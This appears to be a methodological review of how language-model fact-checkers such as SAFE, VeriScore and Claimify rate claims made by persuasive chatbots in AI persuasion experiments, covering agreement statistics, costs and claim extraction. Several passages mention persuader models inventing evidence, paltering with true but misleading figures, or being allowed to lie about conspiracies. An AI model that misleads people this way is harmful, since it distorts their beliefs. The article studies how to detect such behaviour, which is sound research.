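# Language models as automated fact-checkers of AI-generated persuasive claims

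## Why AI persuasion studies use language models to check facts

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether statements are true. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) traces it to the needs of journalism, where false stories spread faster than reporters can examine them. Researchers who study AI persuasion have since begun to use it too. In their experiments, a participant chats with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which tries to change the participant's mind about a policy, a candidate or a conspiracy theory. A second model (the checker) then rates the claims made by the first (the persuader), usually with the help of web search. The rating is often an accuracy score from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

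Because the language model makes mistakes, researchers hire professional fact-checkers to rate a small part of the same material, called the validation sample. They then judge the model by comparing its ratings with the human ones.

### The problem of scale

A checkable claim is a statement specific enough for public evidence to show it true or false, such as "Inflation in Britain peaked at 11.1% in October 2022" but not "families deserve better". Persuasive chatbots make many checkable claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a persuasive chatbot and extracted 12,681 claims from the transcripts, with a median of seven per conversation. The largest experiment so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), included more than 91,000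 conversations and 466,769 claims.

The number of claims per conversation may also be growing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reused a prompt from the larger study with a newer model and found about 2.9 times as many claims per message as that study's average. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, although they did not compare the two models under controlled conditions.

The time a person needs to check one claim depends on the purpose of the check. Fact-checkers interviewed for NYU's *True or false* described choosing a claim, putting it in context, consulting data and outside experts, deciding on a rating, and writing up and publishing the result. Guo and colleagues put the time for such a check at several hours or even days. A rating for an experiment can be faster because it needs no published article. In the user study *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked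 data-driven news articles with AI tools available and reached an average of 6.0 verdicts in sessions of 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict.

Even at four minutes per claim, checking by hand takes too long at this scale. One person would need 845 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to check the 12,681 claims from the chatbot study. The 466,769 claims would take about 31,000 hours, or 15 years of forty-hour weeks. Researchers also need a second rater to measure how much people agree with each other, which doubles both figures.

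There are also few professional fact-checkers to hire. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects, down from a high of 464 in 2024. Volunteers are easier to find, but they work differently. According to *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), a professional checking a claim about how many people bought a product will cross-reference the year, look at how shops and online retailers count purchases, and break the figure down by country, while a volunteer will probably search and trust an overall number. The volunteers were also poor judges of their own work, as they were only 4% more accurate on claims they found easy.

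### The hand audit of 2024

Before 2025, researchers dealt with the problem by checking very little. In *ChatGPT Output Regarding Compulsory Vaccination and COVID-19 Vaccine Conspiracy*, for example, two of the researchers themselves graded a single day's answers from ChatGPT in January 2023.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known case. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. They then had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue them out of it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. Much of this result's interest depends on the model having told the truth. If it had invented evidence, the study would have shown that a model can change people's beliefs by misleading them, which would be a much less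 welcome finding.

One professional fact-checker rated all 128 claims in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main groups of conspiracy theories. The fact-checker marked 127 claims (99.2%) as true, one as misleading and none as false, and found no liberal or conservative bias in any of them.

*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a news release summarising the notice, Phelan wrote that the authors had found inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public data. Neither problem concerned the fact-check. The authors deposited a corrected dataset that September, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which lowers the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The effect is still about 20%.

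If the 128 claims were a random sample of everything the persuader wrote, finding one that fell short of "true" would put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of such claims at about 4.3%. That would be good evidence that the persuader was not making things up on a large scale.

That supposition is generous, though. The paper describes the conversations as "representative example conversations", which is not the same as a random draw. Claims from the same conversation also tend to be true or false together, so 128 of them provide less information than 128 independent claims. The audit could also have missed rare problems. In 1.2% of cases, the participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and the persuader was instructed to argue against a true belief. Those conversations are the first place to look for false claims, but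 the audit may well have included none of them. Only one fact-checker rated the claims, so we also can't tell whether another professional would have given the same ratings.

The audit is weakest as a basis for comparison, because it covered one persuader doing one job, and in nearly every conversation the facts supported the persuader's position. Later studies allow more comparisons. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), several leading models argued either for or against conspiracy theories and were allowed to lie. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues on the 2024 US presidential election, which Vargiu and Nai summarise in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), some chatbots argued for Kamala Harris and others for Donald Trump, and the team checked thousands of their statements. Accuracy is one of the outcomes in such studies, and researchers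 want to know whether it differs between models, instructions or political sides.

Detecting a difference in accuracy between conditions takes far more data than confirming that claims are mostly accurate overall. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% accurate claims to 90%, a researcher needs roughly 430 claims in each condition, even if every claim is independent of the others. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion prompts, and comparing those alone would take almost 3,500 ratings, which a determined team could do by hand. But they also tested 19 models, and a sample of that size for every combination of model and prompt would require about 65,000 ratings. A language model that can check every claim overnight is very attractive at that scale, provided that someone has measured its errors.

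### Three meanings of "accurate"

It helps to define "accurate" before measuring a fact-checker's errors. The word can refer to whether a claim is true, whether it fits the evidence the checker found, or whether the whole argument leaves a correct impression, and these judgments can differ.

Suppose a persuader argues for a railway subsidy and writes that passenger numbers on a certain line rose by 40% in 2022. Official statistics confirm the figure, but the checker's search finds only a 2021 newspaper article about falling numbers, so the checker gives the claim a score of 20. The checker may have read the article correctly, but its search missed the relevant evidence. The opposite error also occurs when websites copy a false figure from one another and the checker finds plenty of support for it.

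*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) treats finding evidence and judging it as separate sources of error. Its results suggest that a correct verdict does not prove the checker had the right evidence. On FEVER, a standard test set of claims with matching evidence from Wikipedia, one search method stayed accurate even though it recovered the complete evidence for eleven fewer claims.

Suppose the line's passenger numbers had halved during the pandemic. After a 40% rise, they are still 30% below where they started. A participant who concludes that the line is booming has formed a false belief from a true claim, which philosophers and psychologists call paltering. A checker that assesses claims one at a time will pass this one, which is correct if the only question is whether the claim is true.

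Researchers use an accuracy score as a proxy for truth, but it measures how well a claim fits the retrieved evidence. A professional fact-checker's rating is also a proxy, because it depends on the evidence that person found, though it is usually a better one. Both mostly miss the impression an argument leaves, unless the rating scheme allows for it. The 2024 audit had a category for misleading claims. The 22 participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* also had one, which they used for 23 of their 133 verdicts, and they called another 15 claims unverifiable. On a scale from 0 to 100, misleading, unverifiable and half-true claims can all score near the middle.

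### Measuring agreement

Studies use several statistics to report how closely a checker matches humans, and the same checker can score high on one and low on another. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

**Percentage agreement** is the share of claims on which two raters give the same verdict. Take 100 claims, each of which a professional and a checker mark as accurate or false:

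| | Checker: accurate | Checker: false |
|---|---|---|
| Professional: accurate | 92 | 3 |
| Professional: false | 3 | 2 |

The checker and the professional agree on 92 + 2 = 94 of the 100 claims, or 94%, but the checker caught only two of the five claims that the professional marked false. When nearly all claims are accurate, two raters who almost always say "accurate" will have high agreement even if neither can spot a false claim.

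**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement to expect by chance, p<sub>e</sub>, if each rater handed out the same number of each verdict at random:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Both raters here mark 95% of claims as accurate, so the agreement expected by chance is p<sub>e</sub> = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both raters had split the claims evenly between accurate and false, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

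Other corrections for chance can give very different results. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used a language model to decide whether participants had described a genuine conspiracy theory, and reported that it agreed with human judgement at 0.80 on Gwet's AC1. AC1 assumes much less chance agreement than kappa does when one verdict dominates. For the table above, AC1 is 0.93 and kappa is 0.37, so an AC1 from one study is not directly comparable with a kappa from another.

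**Correlation** applies to scores instead of verdicts. The usual version, Pearson's r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It uses only each score's distance from that rater's own average, which means that a constant difference between the raters has no effect on it. Here a checker scores every claim 20 points lower than the professional does:

| Claim | Professional | Checker |
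|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 40 |
| E | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 68 | 48 |

The correlation is exactly 1. But many studies also count a claim as accurate only if it scores above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50, the professional's ratings make four of the five claims accurate (80%), while the checker's make only two accurate (40%). A constant shift has little effect on a comparison of average scores between two conditions, because it cancels out, but it can badly distort an estimate of how many claims were false.

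Even a small change in the cut-off for accuracy matters when many claims score exactly at it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, which put 95.7% of claims in that category. Another 284 claims scored exactly 50. Counting those as accurate too would raise the figure to 97.9% and cut the number of inaccurate claims by more than half.

**Intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between claims rather than differences between ratings of the same claim. Researchers use it to test whether a checker gives consistent scores when they run it again. If three claims score 90, 50 and 10 on the first run and 88, 54 and 8 on the second, the ICC is above 0.99. If scores for the same claim vary as much between runs as scores for different claims do, the ICC is about zero. A checker with a high ICC is consistent,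 but it may still make the same mistake every time.

The ICC can also compare a checker with a person, but the result depends on which version is used. For the table of five claims, the "consistency" version gives 1 because it ignores constant differences between the two, while the "absolute agreement" version gives 0.65 because it counts those differences as error.

**AUC**, short for "area under the curve", measures how well scores separate accurate claims from false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose the checker gives scores of 90, 70 and 40 to three claims the professional marked as accurate, and 60 and 20 to two marked as false. The accurate claim has the higher score in five of the six possible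 pairs, all except 40 against 60, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Like correlation, AUC depends on the order of the scores, not their level. If the checker had scored all five claims 20 points lower, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the number of claims above a cut-off of 50 would fall from three to one.

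## How the SAFE pipeline rates a long answer

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses a language model and Google Search to check a long text one claim at a time. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2024 in *Long-form factuality in large language models* to measure how often chatbots get facts wrong in long answers. GPT-4 wrote the 2,280 test questions, which cover 38 topics. According to DailyAI, the checker ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and cheaper model. Many later checkers build on SAFE's design or try to improve it.

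### What SAFE took from FActScore

The idea of splitting an answer into small pieces comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The paper found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed truth and error, so it split each biography into short claims that each contain one piece of information. It calls these claims "atomic facts", although some are false. A text's FActScore is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%.

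After freelancers rated the claims, Min and colleagues built an automated version that estimated a model's overall score with less than 2% error. Its ratings of individual claims may be less accurate than that figure suggests, because errors can cancel out in an average.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the method: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well for them.

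Like FActScore, SAFE splits an answer into separate claims. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), it reuses FActScore's prompt for this step, adding only a short task description. The main change is that SAFE uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check claims on almost any subject. But searching for "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" is of little use without the film's name, so SAFE also rewrites each claim to stand alone.

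### One answer, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Marlow Head Lighthouse, and it replies: "Marlow Head Lighthouse opened in 1874 and stands 31 metres tall. Its light became automatic in 1989 because the last keeper retired. Lighthouses also appear on many postage stamps." The lighthouse, the answer and the search results used to check it are all invented.

SAFE first splits the three sentences into five claims: the opening date, the height, the date of automation, the keeper's retirement and the postage stamps. This split drops the word "because", so SAFE will never check whether the retirement caused the automation.

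Next, the model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "Its light became automatic in 1989" becomes "The light of Marlow Head Lighthouse became automatic in 1989", and "the last keeper" becomes "the last keeper of Marlow Head Lighthouse".

The model then checks whether each claim helps to answer the question, and drops the one about stamps. When Song and colleagues ran this step on five texts, it removed 11% of the claims, but more than half of those were relevant.

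For each remaining claim, the model writes a Google query, reads the results and writes another, five times by default. It might start with "Marlow Head Lighthouse automation date" and follow up on a harbour authority's website that appears in the results. Finally, it compares the claim with everything it has found and chooses a label:

| Claim | What the searches return | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1874 | Two local history pages give 1874 | Supported |
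| Stands 31 metres tall | A tourist site gives 31 metres | Supported |
| Light became automatic in 1989 | The harbour authority gives 1986 | Not supported |
| Last keeper retired | Nothing about the keeper | Not supported |
| Lighthouses appear on stamps | No search | Irrelevant |

Two of the four relevant claims have support, so the answer's factual precision is 50%. The label "not supported" covers both a wrong date and a claim that may well be true but isn't documented online. A researcher who reads the label as "false" would count two false claims here, although the evidence contradicts only one.

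Wei and colleagues also wanted to reward answers for being informative, so SAFE's final score includes a measure of recall. If S is the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones and K the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain, then:

P = S / (S + N)

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 10, the lighthouse answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.2, which gives an F1@K of 0.29. Persuasion researchers mostly need precision, since adding more facts to a message does not make it more truthful.

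### What it costs

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count up to 13 calls for each relevant claim: one to rewrite it, one to judge its relevance, five to write queries, five to run them and one to reach a verdict. The lighthouse answer would take as many as 54 calls, plus those to split the sentences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, ran SAFE on biographies without parallel processing, and each biography took 28.7 minutes and cost $0.49.

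Human annotators cost far more than SAFE. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hired three professional annotators to check claims from chatbot answers and paid about $7.50 per claim. At that price, checking the 12,681 claims in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot study would cost about $95,000. Running SAFE on the study's 1,500 conversations would cost about $740, even if each conversation took as much work to check as a biography.

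### How accurate was it?

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on about 16,000 claims that people had already rated. As VentureBeat reported, SAFE gave the same label as the human raters 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76.

These figures give a best case for SAFE's accuracy. If SAFE and the human raters were both right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on all of the 72% and on 76% of the remaining 28%:

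0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76 ≈ 0.93

On the same assumption, the human raters were right at most 79% of the time. The second figure comes from only 100 disagreements, so from sampling error alone, SAFE's best case could range from about 91% to 95%.

But SAFE and the human raters can agree and both be wrong, and re-examining only their disagreements cannot reveal such errors. If both were wrong on 5% of the claims they agreed about, SAFE's accuracy would be 90%, and at 10% it would be 86%. Some shared errors are likely, because a mistake on Wikipedia could mislead both. The human raters worked from Wikipedia, and SAFE's Google searches for a person's name tend to return Wikipedia and sites that copy it.

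The human raters were also limited to fewer sources than SAFE. Song and colleagues point out that the validation used only FActScore's biographies, and Min's freelancers had to judge those against English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true but does not appear on Flaherty's Wikipedia page. SAFE may therefore have beaten the human raters in some cases because it had better sources rather than better judgement.

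Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which three annotators with full internet access rated 786 claims from biographies. SAFE matched the majority verdict on 84% of them, which is respectable but well below 93%.

Wei and colleagues called SAFE's performance "superhuman", but the AI researcher Gary Marcus reasonably objected that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". If crowd workers were right 79% of the time, a professional who was right 97% of the time would also beat them, and would make fewer than half as many mistakes as SAFE. The validation included no professional fact-checkers, so it cannot show how SAFE compares with them. Checking film credits and dates of birth also takes little of the work that professionals do on harder claims, such as finding out how a sales figure was compiled.

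### How SAFE and its successors fared later

Zhao and colleagues built a cheaper checker called BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation). It first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page, and it rewrites the claim and runs a single Google search only if the page does not support it. BAFE matched the annotators on 89% of the 786 claims, compared with 70% for the original FActScore method. Checking each biography cost about 7 cents and took about seven minutes.

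However, BAFE's design is biased toward accepting claims, because it rechecks only those that fail the first check. This helps when most claims are true and Wikipedia leaves things out, but it is less suitable for a study whose main purpose is to catch false claims.

Overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a checker catches false claims. Zheng and colleagues measured this directly, using chatbot answers with human labels from Wan's *FaStFact* (2025). With GPT-4.1 as its model, SAFE rated 66% of the unsupported claims as supported. If unsupported claims count as false, SAFE's sensitivity (the share of false claims it marks false) was only 34%.

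The same test covered several successors. VeriScore is designed to extract only checkable claims, and FIRE keeps searching until it can reach a verdict. To save time, *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses one fine-tuned model to extract and rate all the claims in a single pass. EAVer, Zheng and colleagues' own system, groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds. Macro-F1 in the table is an overall score out of 100 that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. The search counts are averages over two test sets.

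| Method | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 61% | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 42% | 72.2 |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% | 64.6 |
| SAFE | 107 | 66% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% | 60.9 |
| FIRE | 38 | 48% | 69.3 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36% | 65.0 |
| EAVer | 3 | 36% | 74.1 |

SAFE ran the most searches and let through the most unsupported claims. GPT-4.1 did better overall without search than inside SAFE. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because it counts only claims worded similarly to one on the human list, and many of the claims SAFE produces when it splits an answer are worded differently. On the other test set, SAFE did slightly better than GPT-4.1 alone. But the published figures there for SAFE and FIRE are almost identical to the second decimal place, which may be a copying error.

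SAFE also did poorly in *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested it with the small model GPT-4o-mini. The paper measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of accurate claims that a checker passes). SAFE averaged 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. With the same model, VeriScore reached 64.5% and the paper's own checker, also called ElementCheck, reached 64.8%. SAFE extracted about 94 claims from an average answer of 465 words, or one claim for every five words. Wang and colleagues scored whole sentences and failed a sentence if any claim extracted from it failed, which penalises splitting text this finely.

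In all three comparisons, the testers had built the system that won. SAFE also ran on models well behind the best available in late 2026, so a similar design with a current model might do much better.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), by a team with no competing checker, found a different pattern of errors. Two people labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had rated. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its main error was rejecting good claims, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' test it had accepted half of the bad ones. The two tests used different texts and labelling rules, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that a checker will make the same kind of error on new material. When Amatya and colleagues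 scored the same answers twice, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them, so some of the noise arises before the checker looks at any evidence.

### From informative answers to advocacy

Wei and colleagues designed SAFE for informative answers to neutral questions. Song and colleagues note that on some topics, such as sports, the questions all begin with phrases like "who", "what" or "can you tell me about". According to *FactAlign* (2024), which reuses SAFE's procedure, the prompts also ask for as many details and examples as possible. Persuasive messages have a different purpose, and they fit each of the assumptions behind FActScore and SAFE less well.

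A message in favour of a sugar tax might read: "A sugar tax is the fair thing to do. Sales of sugary drinks fell by 12% in its first year. Our children deserve no less." Only the second sentence is a checkable claim, but SAFE extracts opinions as well as factual claims. Song and colleagues saw it extract "I am 1000% better", for example. The model must then either label the opinions irrelevant or look for support that cannot exist. If the sales figure is right, the message could score anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on how the model treats the other two sentences.

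If the checker labels every opinion "not supported", it can create a false difference between the conditions of an experiment. Suppose two persuaders each make eight accurate claims, but one adds two opinions and the other adds six. The first scores 80% and the second 57%, although neither has said anything false.

Political claims are also more open to dispute than claims about birthplaces. A search on whether minimum wages reduce employment will find economists on both sides, and a checker that must choose between "supported" and "not supported" may base its rating on whichever studies appear first.

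Another problem is that SAFE weights all claims equally, so a message with nine true background facts and one false central claim scores 90%. Checkers may also be less accurate on the claims that matter most. Niwa and colleagues marked which claims in a chatbot's answer directly addressed the question and which were supplementary. All six models they tested were less accurate on the direct claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, though the gap was statistically significant for only three.

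SAFE's relevance check makes little sense when there is no question to answer, and a participant in a persuasion experiment may have typed only "I'm not so sure". If a false aside about a politician has nothing to do with the policy under discussion, SAFE might also leave it unrated, even though it can change minds.

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could produce reliably. A model told to persuade with a lot of evidence may therefore become less accurate just by writing more, even if it has no tendency to deceive.

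SAFE's model rates each claim without seeing the surrounding argument, which may work better for advocacy than for neutral text. Niwa and colleagues found that context can sway a checker badly. When they showed one small open model the full answer around each claim, the share of claims it labelled "supported" rose from 54% to 93%, even though they had told it to judge only the claim. The two commercial models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, were much less affected.

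Researchers can adapt SAFE to other kinds of text by changing its input. For clinical and legal cases, *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a version in which a model first reduces each question and answer to a few one-sentence statements that bear on the decision. SAFE checks those statements, and the model combines the labels into a verdict. A persuasion study needs a similar first stage that separates checkable claims from appeals and predictions and preserves the qualifications in the original message. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 12.7% of the claims SAFE extracted were incomplete, about half of them because SAFE had left out a condition the claim depended on.

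## Extracting checkable claims from a persuasive conversation

Before a checker can rate a persuader's claims, researchers have to decide what counts as one claim. Claim extraction turns a message into a list of statements that make sense on their own. These choices change both the number of claims in a study and the share rated false, even if the checker's evidence and judgement stay the same.

### One message, three procedures

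Suppose a persuader argues for lower speed limits and writes this about Carnford, an invented town:

> Carnford cut its speed limit to 20 mph in 2021. Road injuries then fell by 30% in two years because drivers slowed down. Critics say the limit cost local shops a fifth of their trade, but a council survey suggests trade may have risen slightly. Every child deserves streets with 30% fewer injuries. Your town would see the same result.

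Suppose also that official records confirm the date and the fall in injuries, and that drivers did slow down a little. But a bypass that opened the same year explains nearly all of the fall in injuries. Critics did blame the limit for lost trade, and the survey did suggest that trade had risen slightly, but tax records show that it stayed flat.

A checker that rates the whole message might give it an accuracy score of 70. With a cut-off of 50, the message counts as accurate, so the study records one rating and no false claims. The table shows the result if the checker rates each claim separately instead.

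| Sentence | Fine splitting | Checkable claims only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carnford has a speed limit (accurate)<br>Carnford cut its speed limit to 20 mph (accurate)<br>Carnford cut its speed limit in 2021 (accurate) | Carnford cut its speed limit to 20 mph in 2021 (accurate) |
| 2 | Road injuries in Carnford fell by 30% in two years (accurate)<br>Drivers in Carnford slowed down (accurate) | Road injuries in Carnford fell by 30% in the two years after the 2021 change (accurate)<br>Injuries in Carnford fell because drivers slowed down (**false**) |
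| 3 | The limit cost Carnford's shops a fifth of their trade (**false**)<br>Trade in Carnford's shops rose (**false**) | Critics say the limit cost Carnford's shops a fifth of their trade (accurate)<br>A council survey suggests trade in Carnford may have risen slightly (accurate) |
| 4 | Every child deserves safer streets (**false**)<br>Carnford has 30% fewer road injuries (accurate) | None |
| 5 | Your town would see the same result (**false**) | None |
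| Rated false | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The two lists have no false claim in common. With fine splitting, the checker penalizes two statements that the persuader never made and two that nobody can check, and it misses the only false claim the persuader made.

### Whole messages or single claims

Rating the whole message lets the checker see every hedge, attribution and "because", and it takes only one rating. Lin and colleagues rated whole messages in their election experiments. But a checker can miss a false detail among true ones. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system that checks answers to financial questions, splits each answer for this reason. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a similar problem with single claims that have several parts. Its checker sometimes accepted these claims when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

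A single score for a whole message is also hard to interpret. A score of 70 could mean one serious falsehood among many true claims or mild exaggeration throughout, and a professional fact-checker who disagrees with the score cannot tell which claim caused the disagreement.

Rating each sentence is a reasonable compromise. Wang and colleagues' checker, ElementCheck, rates simple sentences whole, which keeps negations, quantities and attributions in place. It examines the parts separately only when a sentence has a long chain of connected facts or several unconnected ones. In their tests, a second search for the uncertain parts helped with complex sentences but made little difference to simple ones. ElementCheck rated an average of 17.5 sentences per answer, while VeriScore rated 33.6 claims.

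### How finely to split

Splitting a text into claims has no natural end point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York contains one claim for each state, but also the claim that California exists. They ran several extractors on the same answers from Microsoft Copilot, with the same language model. SAFE produced 22,786 claims, VeriScore produced 7,420, and their own extractor, Claimify, produced 12,406. A total such as the 466,769 claims in the largest persuasion experiment therefore depends on the extractor as well as what the persuader wrote.

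Splitting text into very small claims can also inflate its measured accuracy by adding trivially true ones. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had turned a remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. Their own extractor, VeriScore, uses a larger unit, defining a checkable claim as a single event or state with any details, such as time or place, that a reader needs to identify it.

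Larger claims have a drawback too, because one wrong detail can make the whole claim false. If a persuader gives the right population for France but the wrong year, a strict checker gives no credit for the population. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the core statement and its details together for the search but scores them separately. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores were slightly closer to human scores than VeriScore's were. The average error was 4–10% lower, at roughly eight percentage points instead of nine.

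For most persuasion studies, I would be wary of

 anything finer than VeriScore's unit, because a detail cut off from its claim is usually either trivial or impossible to check.

### Restoring context

Each extracted claim needs the names, dates and places that the original sentence left to context. VeriScore gives its model the user's question, along with up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after it. In a persuasion study, the extractor should also be given the participant's last message, since a reply such as "Yes, but that figure is from before the pandemic" makes no sense without it. The extractor needs the date of the conversation too. Claimify discarded a sentence about solar power "10 years from now" partly because the context didn't include the current year.

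It is hard to tell from a claim alone whether it has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulation. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that he opposes rules on AI and would then call the claim false.

They therefore test whether a claim includes enough context by checking whether adding more changes the verdict. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, and the checker searches for evidence on both versions. With Google Search, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extractor. Some verdicts may have differed because the two searches found different pages.

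Adding context can also introduce errors if the extractor guesses wrongly. Claimify puts inferred words in brackets so that a reviewer can see them. If a sentence still has two plausible readings, Claimify drops all of it, including any clear claims it contains. Researchers who use this rule should count the dropped sentences in each condition, because a persuader could raise its measured accuracy by being ambiguous.

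### Opinions, predictions, anecdotes and generalities

Many persuasive sentences mix checkable and uncheckable material. Claimify rewrites them to keep only the checkable part. For instance, it keeps the figure of 600 rotations per second from a sentence about neutron stars spinning at "mind blowing speeds". It treats opinions, interpretations, speculation, advice and generic statements as uncheckable.

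Some cases need a further rule:

- **Predictions:** "Your town would see the same result" is uncheckable, but "the council forecasts 30% fewer injuries" is a checkable claim about a forecast.
- **Anecdotes:** VeriScore skips personal stories, which is sensible for human writing. But if a chatbot writes "as a father of two", the claim is false, and no search is necessary to know it. A persuasion study should count such claims separately.
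- **Vague generalities:** "Studies show that slower roads are safer" names no study. Researchers can label it too vague to check and report how often each persuader does this.

People don't always agree on what is checkable. When three annotators familiar with language technology labelled sentences for Metropolitansky and Larson, their agreement in the first practice round was only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. It reached 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements.

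A strict extractor avoids opinions but also misses facts. In the same paper's tests, VeriScore left out 97% of the uncheckable material but captured only 56% of the checkable material. An extractor that strict may keep nearly half of the checkable material from reaching the checker. SAFE captured 87% of the checkable material but left out only 26% of the rest. Claimify did well on both measures, at 88% and 89%, though its developers designed the test.

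SAFE uses a relevance check to remove unsuitable claims after extraction, but Song and colleagues object that this step also discards checkable ones. In one example, someone asked what beautifully decorated castles looked like inside, and SAFE discarded the reply's claim about when builders worked on Castello Maniace in Sicily. The items that SAFE correctly removed were tautologies or not claims at all, and a better extractor would not have produced them. VeriScore therefore has no relevance step.

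A drawback of that choice is that VeriScore gives credit for true claims unrelated to the question. When Amatya and colleagues added a relevance filter, the share of supported claims in long answers fell by 4–7 percentage points for biographies and 11–15 for general questions. But the filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed, so persuasion studies are probably better off without one.

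### Weighting claims by importance

Most checkers count every claim equally. The alternative is to give claim *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and set *f<sub>i</sub>* to 1 if it is false and 0 if it is accurate:

weighted share false = Σ w<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub>

In the Carnford message, the argument depends mostly on the claim that slower driving caused the fall in injuries. If that claim has a weight of 3, the fall itself a weight of 2 and the other three claims a weight of 1 each, the weighted share of false claims is 3/8, or 37.5%, compared with 20% unweighted.

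*VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary answers, weights claims by risk. Political arguments have no equally obvious scale, so the weights depend on someone's judgement of what matters. Whoever sets them should not know the accuracy scores or which condition a message came from. Reporting the unweighted share first is also safer, because readers can then see how much the weights change it.

### Incomplete and missing facts

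Liu and colleagues, who developed the VeriFact checker, distinguish between incomplete and missing facts. An incomplete fact is an extracted claim that lacks something a reader needs to interpret it. A missing fact is a connection in the original text, such as a causal or temporal one, that no extracted claim captures. From an answer about gold, SAFE extracted the claim that the price could fall by 20–50% but left out the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears. It also missed a causal link in the same answer.

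Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted. Of the incomplete claims, 38% had an ambiguous reference, the main fault apart from lost conditions, and 6% lacked one side of a comparison. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 facts per answer and missed 1.24.

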